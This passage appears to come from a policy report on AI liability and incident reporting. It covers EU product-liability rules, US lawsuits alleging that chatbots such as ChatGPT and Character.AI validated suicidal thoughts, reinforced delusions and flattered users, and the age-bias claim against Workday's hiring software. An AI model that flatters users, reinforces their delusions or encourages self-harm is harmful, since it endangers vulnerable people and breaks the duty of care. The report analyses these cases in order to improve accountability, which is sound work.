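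Financial loss counts only when it follows from one of the three types of damage. If a defective product puts a self-employed plumber in hospital for a month, its manufacturer owes him the month's income. He cannot claim the same loss under the directive if it happens because a faulty credit score stopped him from getting a loan for a van. Under the recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination are not in themselves grounds for a claim. The rejected job candidates and refused borrowers in the Commission's draft guidance therefore have to rely on other laws. The best option is often EU equality law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once a candidate shows facts that suggest discrimination.

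A reasonable argument for leaving out pure economic loss is that a manufacturer could not estimate or insure what it might owe, since one software error can cost thousands of people small sums and then cost their customers and landlords smaller ones. This argument is weaker for discrimination, because the victims are the people the system assessed.

The directive is less clear about a chatbot's words. It treats software as a product but not information, so a person harmed by an error in an e-book cannot claim under it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the older rules to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who hurt her foot by following the advice could not claim, because the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot is software that produces information, so the same advice from a chatbot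 could be argued either way. An injured user's lawyers would argue that the software's design caused the mistake, and the company's lawyers would argue that the claim was about information.

### Presumptions when the proof is missing

Article 10 of the directive requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect. Manufacturers cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning, and they have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including misuse by children. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

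Courts can then make the claimant's task easier in four ways:

1. *Disclosure.* If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets.
2. *Presumed defect.* The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A product without the logging that the law requires is one example of a broken rule.
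3. *Presumed causation.* If the product is defective and the damage is "typically consistent" with that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. *Excessive difficulty.* If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A claimant who relies on the fourth does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove.

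Suppose the AI controller in an insulin pump gives a patient far too much insulin overnight, and she suffers a brain injury. If the manufacturer withholds the pump's logs, the court presumes the pump was defective. Brain injury is a known result of a severe overdose, so the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury, and the manufacturer loses unless it can show another explanation.

Suppose a man becomes delusional after months of talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything he said. Even if a court finds the chatbot defective, the third presumption may not help him. Lawmakers expected judges to decide what damage is typical mainly by looking at similar cases, and few courts have examined any. His claim could be weaker if similar harms were never recorded as incidents.

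He would have to rely on the fourth presumption, but the directive does not define how probable "likely" is. According to the recitals, national courts often demand a high degree of probability, and the new test is lighter. This helps claimants in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced. In Ireland, where claimants already win if their case is more likely than not, the presumption adds little unless "likely" means a probability below 50%. A claimant whose only evidence is a relative risk of 1.5, which implies a 33% probability of causation, would probably lose in both countries.

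The EU's Court of Justice made similar allowances in two earlier rulings that, according to Mondaq, prepared the way for the directive. In 2015 it held that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. In 2017 it let national courts infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine had caused an illness, despite the lack of scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling could help people suing AI companies, since every user of one version runs the same model. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a model's answers also depend on the conversation.

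Claimants have three years to sue after they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their right to sue normally ends 10 years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for an injury that is slow to appear.

### The directive that the EU dropped

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered companies that use AI as well as those that make it, and harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have reduced the evidence that claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed causation.

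That presumption covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The claimant still had to prove that the output caused the damage. If a rejected job candidate had shown that the provider neglected its duty to check for bias, the court would have presumed that this neglect affected her score, but she would still have had to show what harm the score caused her.

Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal on 11 February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, the Parliament's internal market committee had called the law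 premature and unnecessary, but Poland, which then chaired the Council of member states, had wanted to keep working on it.

Without the AI Liability Directive, a person with a fault-based claim depends entirely on 27 national systems, which are more fragmented than the rules the directive would have produced. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive itself would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She had a point, because member states write directives into national law in their own ways.

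### Two teenagers and two lawsuits

The best-known claims over chatbots are American. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, an app whose users converse with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google. The complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* alleges that he withdrew from ordinary life, that a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character had romantic and sexual exchanges with him, and that its last messages urged him to "come home". It also states that a therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder in the months before he died.

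In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. She also held that the app was a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in the conversations. The EU directive draws a similar line between software and information. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the complaint's facts are true, so Conway made no finding about why Sewell died. Nobody will make one in that case, because in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms.

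Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. It also alleges that OpenAI had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If true, this would support the design defect claim by suggesting that a safer design was available.

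OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. It argued that Adam had suffered suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, including by getting around its safeguards. No court has yet decided which side is right.

Raine is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which California's state courts are handling together in San Francisco. The group began in February 2026 with 12 cases according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), or 13 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product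 liability cases*, 2026). None of the cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December.

### Prior illness, misuse and suicide

OpenAI's answer in *Raine* contains the main defences that chatbot companies can use.

If the injured person was already ill, a company can argue that they would have died or become sicker anyway. Under American law, an existing illness does not excuse a defendant for making it worse. In California, a product also need not be the only cause of a harm if it was a substantial factor. But an existing illness does make it harder to prove that the product probably caused the harm, and the doubling rule from toxic exposure cases would have a perverse effect for people who were already ill.

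Suppose that, among 1,000 people with bipolar disorder, 50 would attempt suicide in a given period without a chatbot and 80 would with one. The relative risk is 1.6, and the probability that the chatbot caused any one of the 80 attempts is 38%. Among healthy users, attempts rise from one in 10,000 to three, so the probability is 67%. Healthy users who attempt suicide would win their cases while ill users would lose, although the chatbot harms ill users 150 times as often. These figures are invented, but the problem could arise in cases like the one reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

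Other families stress that the person who died had no illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced a suit in October over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about philosophy for three months. The suit alleges that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The argument works by elimination, which proves little when many cases lack the usual causes. In 2018 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that 54% of people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition.

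OpenAI's terms forbid users to get around its safeguards, but in California a company generally remains liable for misuse it could have foreseen, though a jury may reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the blame. Developers can now foresee that a teenager might tell a chatbot his questions are for a story, since they test for that trick themselves. Since January 2026, a California statute has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously when it caused the harm, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

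**Suicide as an intervening act.** Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that breaks the chain of causation, so nobody else was liable. They made exceptions where the defendant had a duty to prevent it, as a hospital does, or had caused a mental condition that took away the person's control. A California appeals court accepted a version of the second exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960).

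A 1988 decision of the California Supreme Court, *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, may help OpenAI. A young man killed himself after counselling from his pastors, and his parents argued that the pastors should have sent him to a psychiatrist. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty, and a chatbot is not a therapist either. But the Nally family complained mainly of a failure to act, while the families suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT took part by validating suicidal thoughts and supplying information. OpenAI also makes design decisions about how agreeable ChatGPT is with hundreds of millions of people, and a pastor makes no comparable decision.

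### Can a chatbot cause these illnesses?

Lawyers for the families would have an easier time if they could start from a relative risk, which is the suicide rate among users divided by the rate among comparable nonusers. The number of suicides among users isn't enough to calculate one. If the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 died by suicide at the world's average rate of about nine per 100,000 a year, there would be about 72,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot contributed to none of them. Some of those people would have talked to it about their plans. OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis aren't enough to calculate a relative risk either.

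In the largest experiment on ordinary use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults for four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot more reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But participants decided how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so it cannot show what would have happened without one.

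*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) compared 106 adults who were given a chatbot with 104 who were put on a waiting list. All had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half on average in the chatbot group, far more than in the waiting-list group. The researchers had designed the chatbot for therapy and monitored its conversations, so the result does not apply to ChatGPT. But it suggests that chatbots could help some distressed users and harm others, in which case a study of all users would understate the harm.

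The best evidence on the other side is a survey of 20,847 people, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). It found that people who used generative AI daily had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. Even if a court treated that as a relative risk of 1.3 and assumed that AI use caused the whole difference, the probability of causation would be 23%. Neither step is safe. The survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, and people who are already depressed may turn to chatbots.

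Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose notes suggested that a chatbot had harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. These cases are good reason to think that chatbots harm some patients, but they don't show how often this happens, because staff recorded chatbot use only when it happened to come up.

None of these studies supports an estimate of the relative risk of suicide or psychosis, so a claimant who had to prove a doubled risk would lose. That does not mean the risk is small. A company could make it measurable by releasing a new version to some users months before others and letting researchers compare the two groups' health records. Companies hold the data for that kind of study but have little incentive to publish a result that claimants could use against them.

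### What a conversation log can prove

Chat logs partly make up for the missing statistics because they record each exposure and may show how the user changed over the following weeks.

A chat log can also bear directly on the but-for test. Suppose a woman writes that she is about to phone her sister, the chatbot persuades her that her family would not understand, and she dies by suicide that night. A jury could infer, without epidemiological evidence, that she would not have died that night but for that reply. If the log shows that she had set a date and written suicide notes before she opened the app, the jury would probably find for the company. Both sides in *Raine* rely on the same conversations.

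A chat log leaves out much of a person's life, such as an argument at school or the use of other apps, and it may include things the user exaggerated or invented. It also cannot show what the user would have done if the chatbot had answered differently. Judges will have to be careful not to infer causation from a transcript because its final pages are so terrible.

The practical obstacle is getting access to the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) links to the site's report on *Emma Doe v. Google*, a lawsuit over a 13-year-old's use of the chatbot Gemini. Her lawyers built the complaint from activity records on her school laptop, which include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. They allege that Google is suppressing the rest. Under the EU directive, if a company failed to hand over such evidence after a court ordered it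 to, the court would presume that its product was defective.

### Medical advice and harm to other people

General causation is much easier to prove when the chatbot's advice led to a physical injury. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. They would not need a new study to show that stopping anti-seizure drugs can kill, but they would have to prove that she followed the schedule and would not have stopped the drugs without it. The chat log may contain evidence on both points.

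A Florida pastor's case is harder to prove. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT's advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of blood vessels in the lungs. His lawyers have to show when he would otherwise have seen a doctor and how much the earlier treatment would have helped, which are questions for medical statistics.

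Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Two lawsuits now concern the same set of conversations he had with ChatGPT. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegation that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing in state court over the killing, and his is suing in federal court over the suicide. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause the federal case because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue in it (Daily Journal, 2026).

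A jury could reasonably accept his mother's estate's claim and reject his own estate's, since the evidence may tie the chatbot more closely to his delusions about her than to his despair afterwards. The EU directive would also treat the two estates differently. His crime would not reduce his mother's claim, because a third party's act does not reduce what a manufacturer owes, but an injured person's own fault can, so his estate could receive less.

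When the user attacks strangers, OpenAI also disputes that it had any duty. A woman has sued over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court agrees, it will not decide whether ChatGPT caused the harm.

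State governments can avoid most of these problems by suing over what a company told its customers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. A state can usually win penalties on such a charge without proving that the product injured a particular person. But a victory would not establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, and the money might never reach the families.

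### Rejected by software

The evidence follows the opposite pattern in claims about biased hiring software. Statistics can show that a tool disadvantaged a group, but not which members would otherwise have been hired. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading example. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

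His central argument is *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without justification, whether or not anyone intended it. In an invented example, software screens 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 equally qualified applicants over 40, and puts forward 300 of the younger group and 200 of the older for interviews. A neutral tool would have put forward about 250 of each, so the older applicants lost about 50 interviews. If one interview in five leads to a job offer, they lost about 10 offers.

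With a sample of that size, the disadvantage is very hard to attribute to chance. But of the 800 older applicants who were turned down, only 50 lost an interview because of the software's bias, and only 10 lost a job. For any given applicant, the probability of having lost an interview this way is about 6%, and the probability of having lost a job is a little more than 1%. Under the rules for toxic exposure, all 800 would lose their cases. If the lost jobs were worth $60,000 each, a court that divided the money equally would award each applicant $750.

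American discrimination law has partly solved this problem for lawsuits against employers. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once workers prove a pattern of deliberate discrimination, courts presume that each rejected applicant was a victim unless the employer shows otherwise. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Court refused to let a group's back pay be calculated from a sample of cases, because the employer had a right to contest each one. It is unclear how either ruling would apply to unintended bias in a vendor's software. A court could order Workday to change a biased tool without identifying anyone who would have been hired.

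In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join Mobley's age claim. She wrote that the critical issue was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, which is the same question for everyone in the group (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Workday had objected that its features could affect applicants differently at different employers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the judge held that such differences do not defeat the claim if one policy has a discriminatory effect overall. The possible size of the group did not change her decision either. She wrote that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (quoted in Fisher Phillips, *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, 2025).

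Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the case grew again on 22 June 2026, when Lin let applicants from outside California use the state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let the plaintiffs continue with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history. Workday denies all the allegations and says that its tools consider only qualifications and that it tests them for harm to protected groups.

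More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, and on 10 November 2026 the company asked Lin to break up the group. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's argument that, for the overwhelming majority, "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Employers choose whether to switch the features on. In their own statements, the plaintiffs describe being rejected by or hearing nothing from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not.

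That comparison can't serve as a control group, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly describe rejections. If it could, it would damage the plaintiffs' case, since applicants seem to have fared no better where the software was off. A useful comparison would cover the share of older and younger applicants who advanced at both sets of employers. The plaintiffs' expert could not make it for age, because the data from Workday and others did not record applicants' ages, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The missing ages are a serious gap in the plaintiffs' case, but they are not evidence that the tools treat older people fairly. Dates of graduation and first employment might fill part of the gap.

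Lin will hear that request on 9 March 2027, together with the plaintiffs' motion to sue as nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability. If she breaks up the age group, each of its 15,000 members will have to pursue their claim alone. They would need to find out which employers had switched the software on and what score it gave them, for a job they probably would not have got anyway.

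## Can the rules count more harmed people without counting everything?

Regulators of banks, medicines and infectious diseases also deal with harms that seem trivial individually or are still unconfirmed. Their methods could help AI incident reporting include many of the people whom current thresholds leave out. Extending compensation to more people is harder, because every mistaken payment costs somebody money.

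### Adding up repeated failures

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to report major failures of their computer systems. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident is normally major if it affects critical services and meets at least two thresholds. It meets one if it affects more than 100,000 customers, or more than 10% of those who use the service. It meets another, for damage to the firm's reputation, if different customers complain repeatedly.

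Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if:

- they happened at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they would pass the test for a major incident.

Suppose a million people use a bank's payment app, and the same bug locks out 40,000 of them in January, another 45,000 in March and another 30,000 in May, for 50 minutes each time. Each failure brings complaints but affects too few people to pass a second threshold. By May the bug has affected 115,000 customers, so the bank has to report it. Banks must check every month for failures that share a cause, though the smallest firms are exempt. The Commission reasons that repeated small failures of this kind can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

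A similar rule in the AI Act could count the job applicants in the earlier example, whom 300 employers wrongly rejected because of the same software. An apparent common cause would be enough, so the software's provider would not have to prove one. But somebody would have to record the individual rejections. According to the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), the AI Act requires no reports of incidents below the "serious" level. The extra work would therefore fall mainly on employers, who would have to pass on complaints that they now settle or ignore.

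The financial rules also measure some harms by their effect on the firm. Under "economic impact", a bank counts its own costs, including any compensation it pays, but not the money its customers lose. EU cybersecurity law has a similar rule for repeated incidents, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024). The rule combines such incidents only to test whether the company's own financial loss passes a threshold. An AI version of these rules would need to count harm to people outside the company.

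Adding up incidents works best when one fault in one product causes all of them. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. DORA treats them as one, which suits a software bug. That approach is harder to apply to people who became ill while using several companies' chatbots for different reasons, over periods longer than six months.

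### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Under the International Health Regulations, a government that finds a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human flu must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours, without waiting to see whether the disease spreads. For cholera, Ebola and some other diseases, officials answer four questions, including whether the outbreak is unusual and whether it could cross borders. They must notify the WHO if the answer to any two is yes.

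Gomez and colleagues think some AI events deserve the same treatment when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and the eventual harm. Theft of a model's weights can meet all three conditions, but California's rule applies only after a death or bodily injury, when a warning is of little use to the people already hurt.

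A list could also protect ordinary users. It could require a company to report whenever its chatbot gave a child instructions for suicide, whether or not the child acted on them. The company can find such a reply in its own logs, so investigators would learn of the fault without anyone having to prove what caused a death. The list would have to stay short, because no authority could examine every harmful reply. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that chatbots gave harmful replies in about 4 million US conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025.

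Early notification can also hurt those who report honestly. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries banned flights from the region within days. An AI company that reports a theft before anyone is hurt may lose customers even if no harm follows. That is a good reason to let regulators receive early reports in confidence.

### Watching for a change in the rate

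Neither method suits continuous harms. For these, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring abnormal changes. The Bank of England's rules are a further precedent for this approach, since they make firms decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

Suppose a company finds that in a normal week 150 of every 100,000 chatbot users show signs of suicidal planning, and that the figure usually stays between 140 and 160. After an update it rises to 190. With 10 million users, that is 4,000 more people in a week. The company would have to report the rise even without evidence that the chatbot had harmed any of them, and a regulator could then ask what the update had changed.

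According to Gomez and colleagues, companies must first agree on categories, since OpenAI and Anthropic now count overlapping but different things. They must then measure continuously instead of publishing an occasional study. No one can set a sensible limit until they have done both. Public databases contain too few incidents to establish a baseline, so the figures would have to come from the developers, probably several of them together.

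The weakness of this approach is that it treats the baseline as acceptable. The 150 people in every 100,000 would never trigger a report, even if the chatbot had been making some of them ill since its launch. A slow increase could also escape notice if the company kept updating the baseline. Regulators could reduce both problems by keeping the baseline at a particular year's rate and comparing companies with each other. An abnormally high rate at one company would then be reportable even if it never changed.

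### Letting injured people report

All these methods depend on a company noticing something. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that affected people report bad experiences with a particular AI system to a body that combines the reports and acts on the patterns. They know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

California, which accepts incident reports from the public, comes closest. The public and developers use the same confidential portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). But reports must still fit the law's four categories, so someone refused a loan or a distressed chatbot user has nothing to report. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor will receive information from the incident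 reports, though passages that companies call trade secrets may be removed.

California's reporting rules may change. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that the state must decide how to sort incident information as it puts the law into practice. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations to expand incident reporting, which the state published in November 2026 and which are not yet law. The other proposals concern emergency shutdowns, independent testing and AI that designs its own successors, so any new reports may well be about dangerous models rather than rejected tenants.

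Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act, but people who know only that they were harmed may not be able to identify a breach to report.

A channel for complaints is not enough by itself. Dai and colleagues compare two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank or lender to the company, which must respond. The researchers know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from analysing the complaints together, although academics have found troubling trends in them. The bureau says it uses complaints to guide its supervision, so Dai and colleagues may be too harsh. By contrast, officials monitor the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for side effects that turn up unusually often after a particular vaccine, and a single report matters mainly as part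 of the count.

AI companies sometimes respond to an informal count of affected users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within about a week after users posted many examples of its flattery on Twitter, some of them dangerous. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT, but no comparable public response followed. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because a popular Twitter post shows that thousands of people have the same problem, while a Reddit thread is mostly a collection of individual stories. They acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix.

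### Finding a pattern in the complaints

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for when complaints show that a system harms one group more than others. If women under 35 are 10% of a bank's loan applicants, they should also send about 10% of the complaints, provided the bank treats everyone alike and all groups are equally willing to complain. After each new complaint, the test checks whether any group's share of complaints exceeds its share of the system's users by a chosen factor, such as 1.5.

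Checking after every complaint makes a false alarm more likely, so the test requires stronger evidence than a single check would. In their experiments, Dai and colleagues capped the probability of ever wrongly flagging any group as over-represented at 10%.

Some groups may simply complain more readily. Investigators have to assume a limit on that difference, and then:

true risk relative to the average ≥ over-representation among complaints / greatest over-reporting

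Suppose a group sends at least 1.75 times its expected share of complaints, and investigators are confident that it reports harm at most 1.25 times as readily as the average. Its members then suffer the harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average person (1.75 ÷ 1.25). This conclusion depends on the 1.25 limit being correct.

Dai and colleagues ran the test on 2021 VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Depending on its settings, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, on dates from 22 February to 20 April 2021. All of these dates came before the published studies that confirmed the pattern. The result makes the method look a little better than it is, because the researchers knew which side effect to look for. Officials in early 2021 would have needed case reports from doctors to point them to it.

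The harder trial used about 183,000 mortgage applications from 2019 that three large American lenders had turned down. Applicants counted as harmed if they had been refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had complained, so the researchers simulated who would. With a factor of 1.2, the test needed on average between 60 and about 2,000 complaints to flag a group, depending on the version and on who complained. With a factor of 1.8, most versions needed thousands, and one flagged no group within 40,000 complaints when financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain. In another simulation, where the applicants in the worst financial position complained most, one version flagged groups whose true risk was only 5% above average.

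These results suggest that complaints can reveal a pattern without anyone first proving a single case, but they are weaker evidence about individuals. In most of the mortgage simulations, the flagged groups had 1.5 to 1.8 times the average risk. If the average is what a fair lender would have produced, a ratio of 1.7 means that unfair treatment caused about 41% of the group's refusals (0.7/1.7). That is ample reason for a regulator to investigate the lender, but any one of those applicants would lose under the doubling rule from toxic exposure cases.

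### One test, two uses

Putting a price on each mistake shows why the same evidence can justify a report but not a payment. Suppose the 1,000 claimants in the earlier example blame an AI system, and 400 of them are right. A strict test recognises half of the harmed people and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest, while a loose test recognises 90% and wrongly accepts 40%. Each report that passes a test takes €100 of an official's time, and compensation is €50,000 a person.

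| | Strict test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed people accepted | 200 | 360 |
| Harmed people missed | 200 | 40 |
| Others accepted in error | 30 | 240 |
| Cost of handling the accepted reports | €23,000 | €60,000 |
| Cost of paying the accepted claims | €11.5 million | €30 million |
| Part of those payments made in error | €1.5 million | €12 million |

For a reporting rule, the loose test costs €37,000 more and identifies 160 more harmed people, or about €230 per additional person. Any of the extra reports might lead a regulator to a fault that is still injuring others, and a mistaken report takes up only some of the company's time.

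Using the loose test for compensation costs an extra €18.5 million. Only €8 million of that goes to people the system harmed, and the other €10.5 million goes to people it did not harm. If a company has to pay, it pays for 240 injuries it did not cause.

The choice between the tests depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The strict test makes 230 mistakes and the loose test 280, so the strict test is better if wrongly refusing a person is as bad as wrongly paying one, which is roughly the view civil courts take. The loose test makes 160 fewer wrong refusals but 210 more wrong payments, so it is better if a wrong refusal is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a wrong payment. A government that caused the harm itself, or that spreads the cost over all taxpayers, could easily hold that view, but imposing it on a single defendant would be harder to justify.

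### A list of presumed injuries

The United States applies a generous test to some vaccine injuries and funds the awards with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market, and in 1986 Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. People with a covered injury must file a claim against the government through the program before they can sue a manufacturer.

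The programme publishes a table of vaccines, injuries and time limits. For example, it lists a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, between three and 42 days after a flu vaccine. If an injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. People whose injuries do not match can still apply, but they have to prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury.

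By 2025 people had filed about 28,000 claims. The programme had decided about 25,000 and compensated about 12,000, paying more than $5 billion. According to the health agency that runs it, about 60% of the compensation came from settlements in which the government had not concluded that a vaccine caused the injury. The programme therefore pays on doubtful evidence, which companies defending themselves in court are seldom willing to do.

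It also has serious faults. The law sets a target of 240 days for a decision, but in 2014 the US Government Accountability Office found that most claims filed since 1999 had taken years. The maximum payment for a death is still the $250,000 that Congress set in 1986, worth more than $700,000 in 2025 money. The government can also shorten the list. In 1995 it removed seizure disorders after the whooping cough vaccine because it considered the scientific evidence too weak. People claiming for those disorders then had to prove causation themselves.

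Covid-19 vaccines show what happens without a list of presumed injuries. They fall under a separate programme, which by mid-2024 had not published one for them. The programme required strong scientific evidence and generally gave people only a year from vaccination to apply. Of more than 13,000 Covid-related claims, most were still undecided and officials had found fewer than 100 eligible, although researchers had known since 2021 that the vaccines raised young men's risk of myocarditis.

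A list for AI injuries could start with harms that have an obvious mechanism, such as brain damage after an insulin pump overdose. The list would help judges decide what damage is "typical" of a defect under the EU's new liability rules. The scheme could also copy the vaccine tax. A levy of €1 a year on each of 100 million users would raise €100 million, enough for 2,000 payments of €50,000. But a careful company would pay as much per user as a careless one, unless the levy rose with the number of each company's injuries.

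Chatbots' effects on mental health could not go on the list yet because nobody knows the relative risk. Leaving them off would do little damage as long as claimants could still prove their own cases, as they can in the vaccine programme. But officials might come to treat absence from the list as evidence against a claim, as they did in Minamata.

### A first payment before the full assessment

The Dutch government tried to help the victims of its childcare benefits scandal faster by paying them a fixed sum before assessing their full losses. In December 2020 it promised €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wronged. Officials first checked each parent's file briefly, without calculating the family's losses. Parents could then ask for a full assessment and claim more if their losses exceeded €30,000.

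By 2025 about 69,000 parents had applied and officials had recognised more than 42,000 of them as victims, up from early estimates of about 26,000. The first payments alone totalled about €1.3 billion. Tens of thousands of families received money without having to prove their losses, which many would probably have struggled to do after years of debt.

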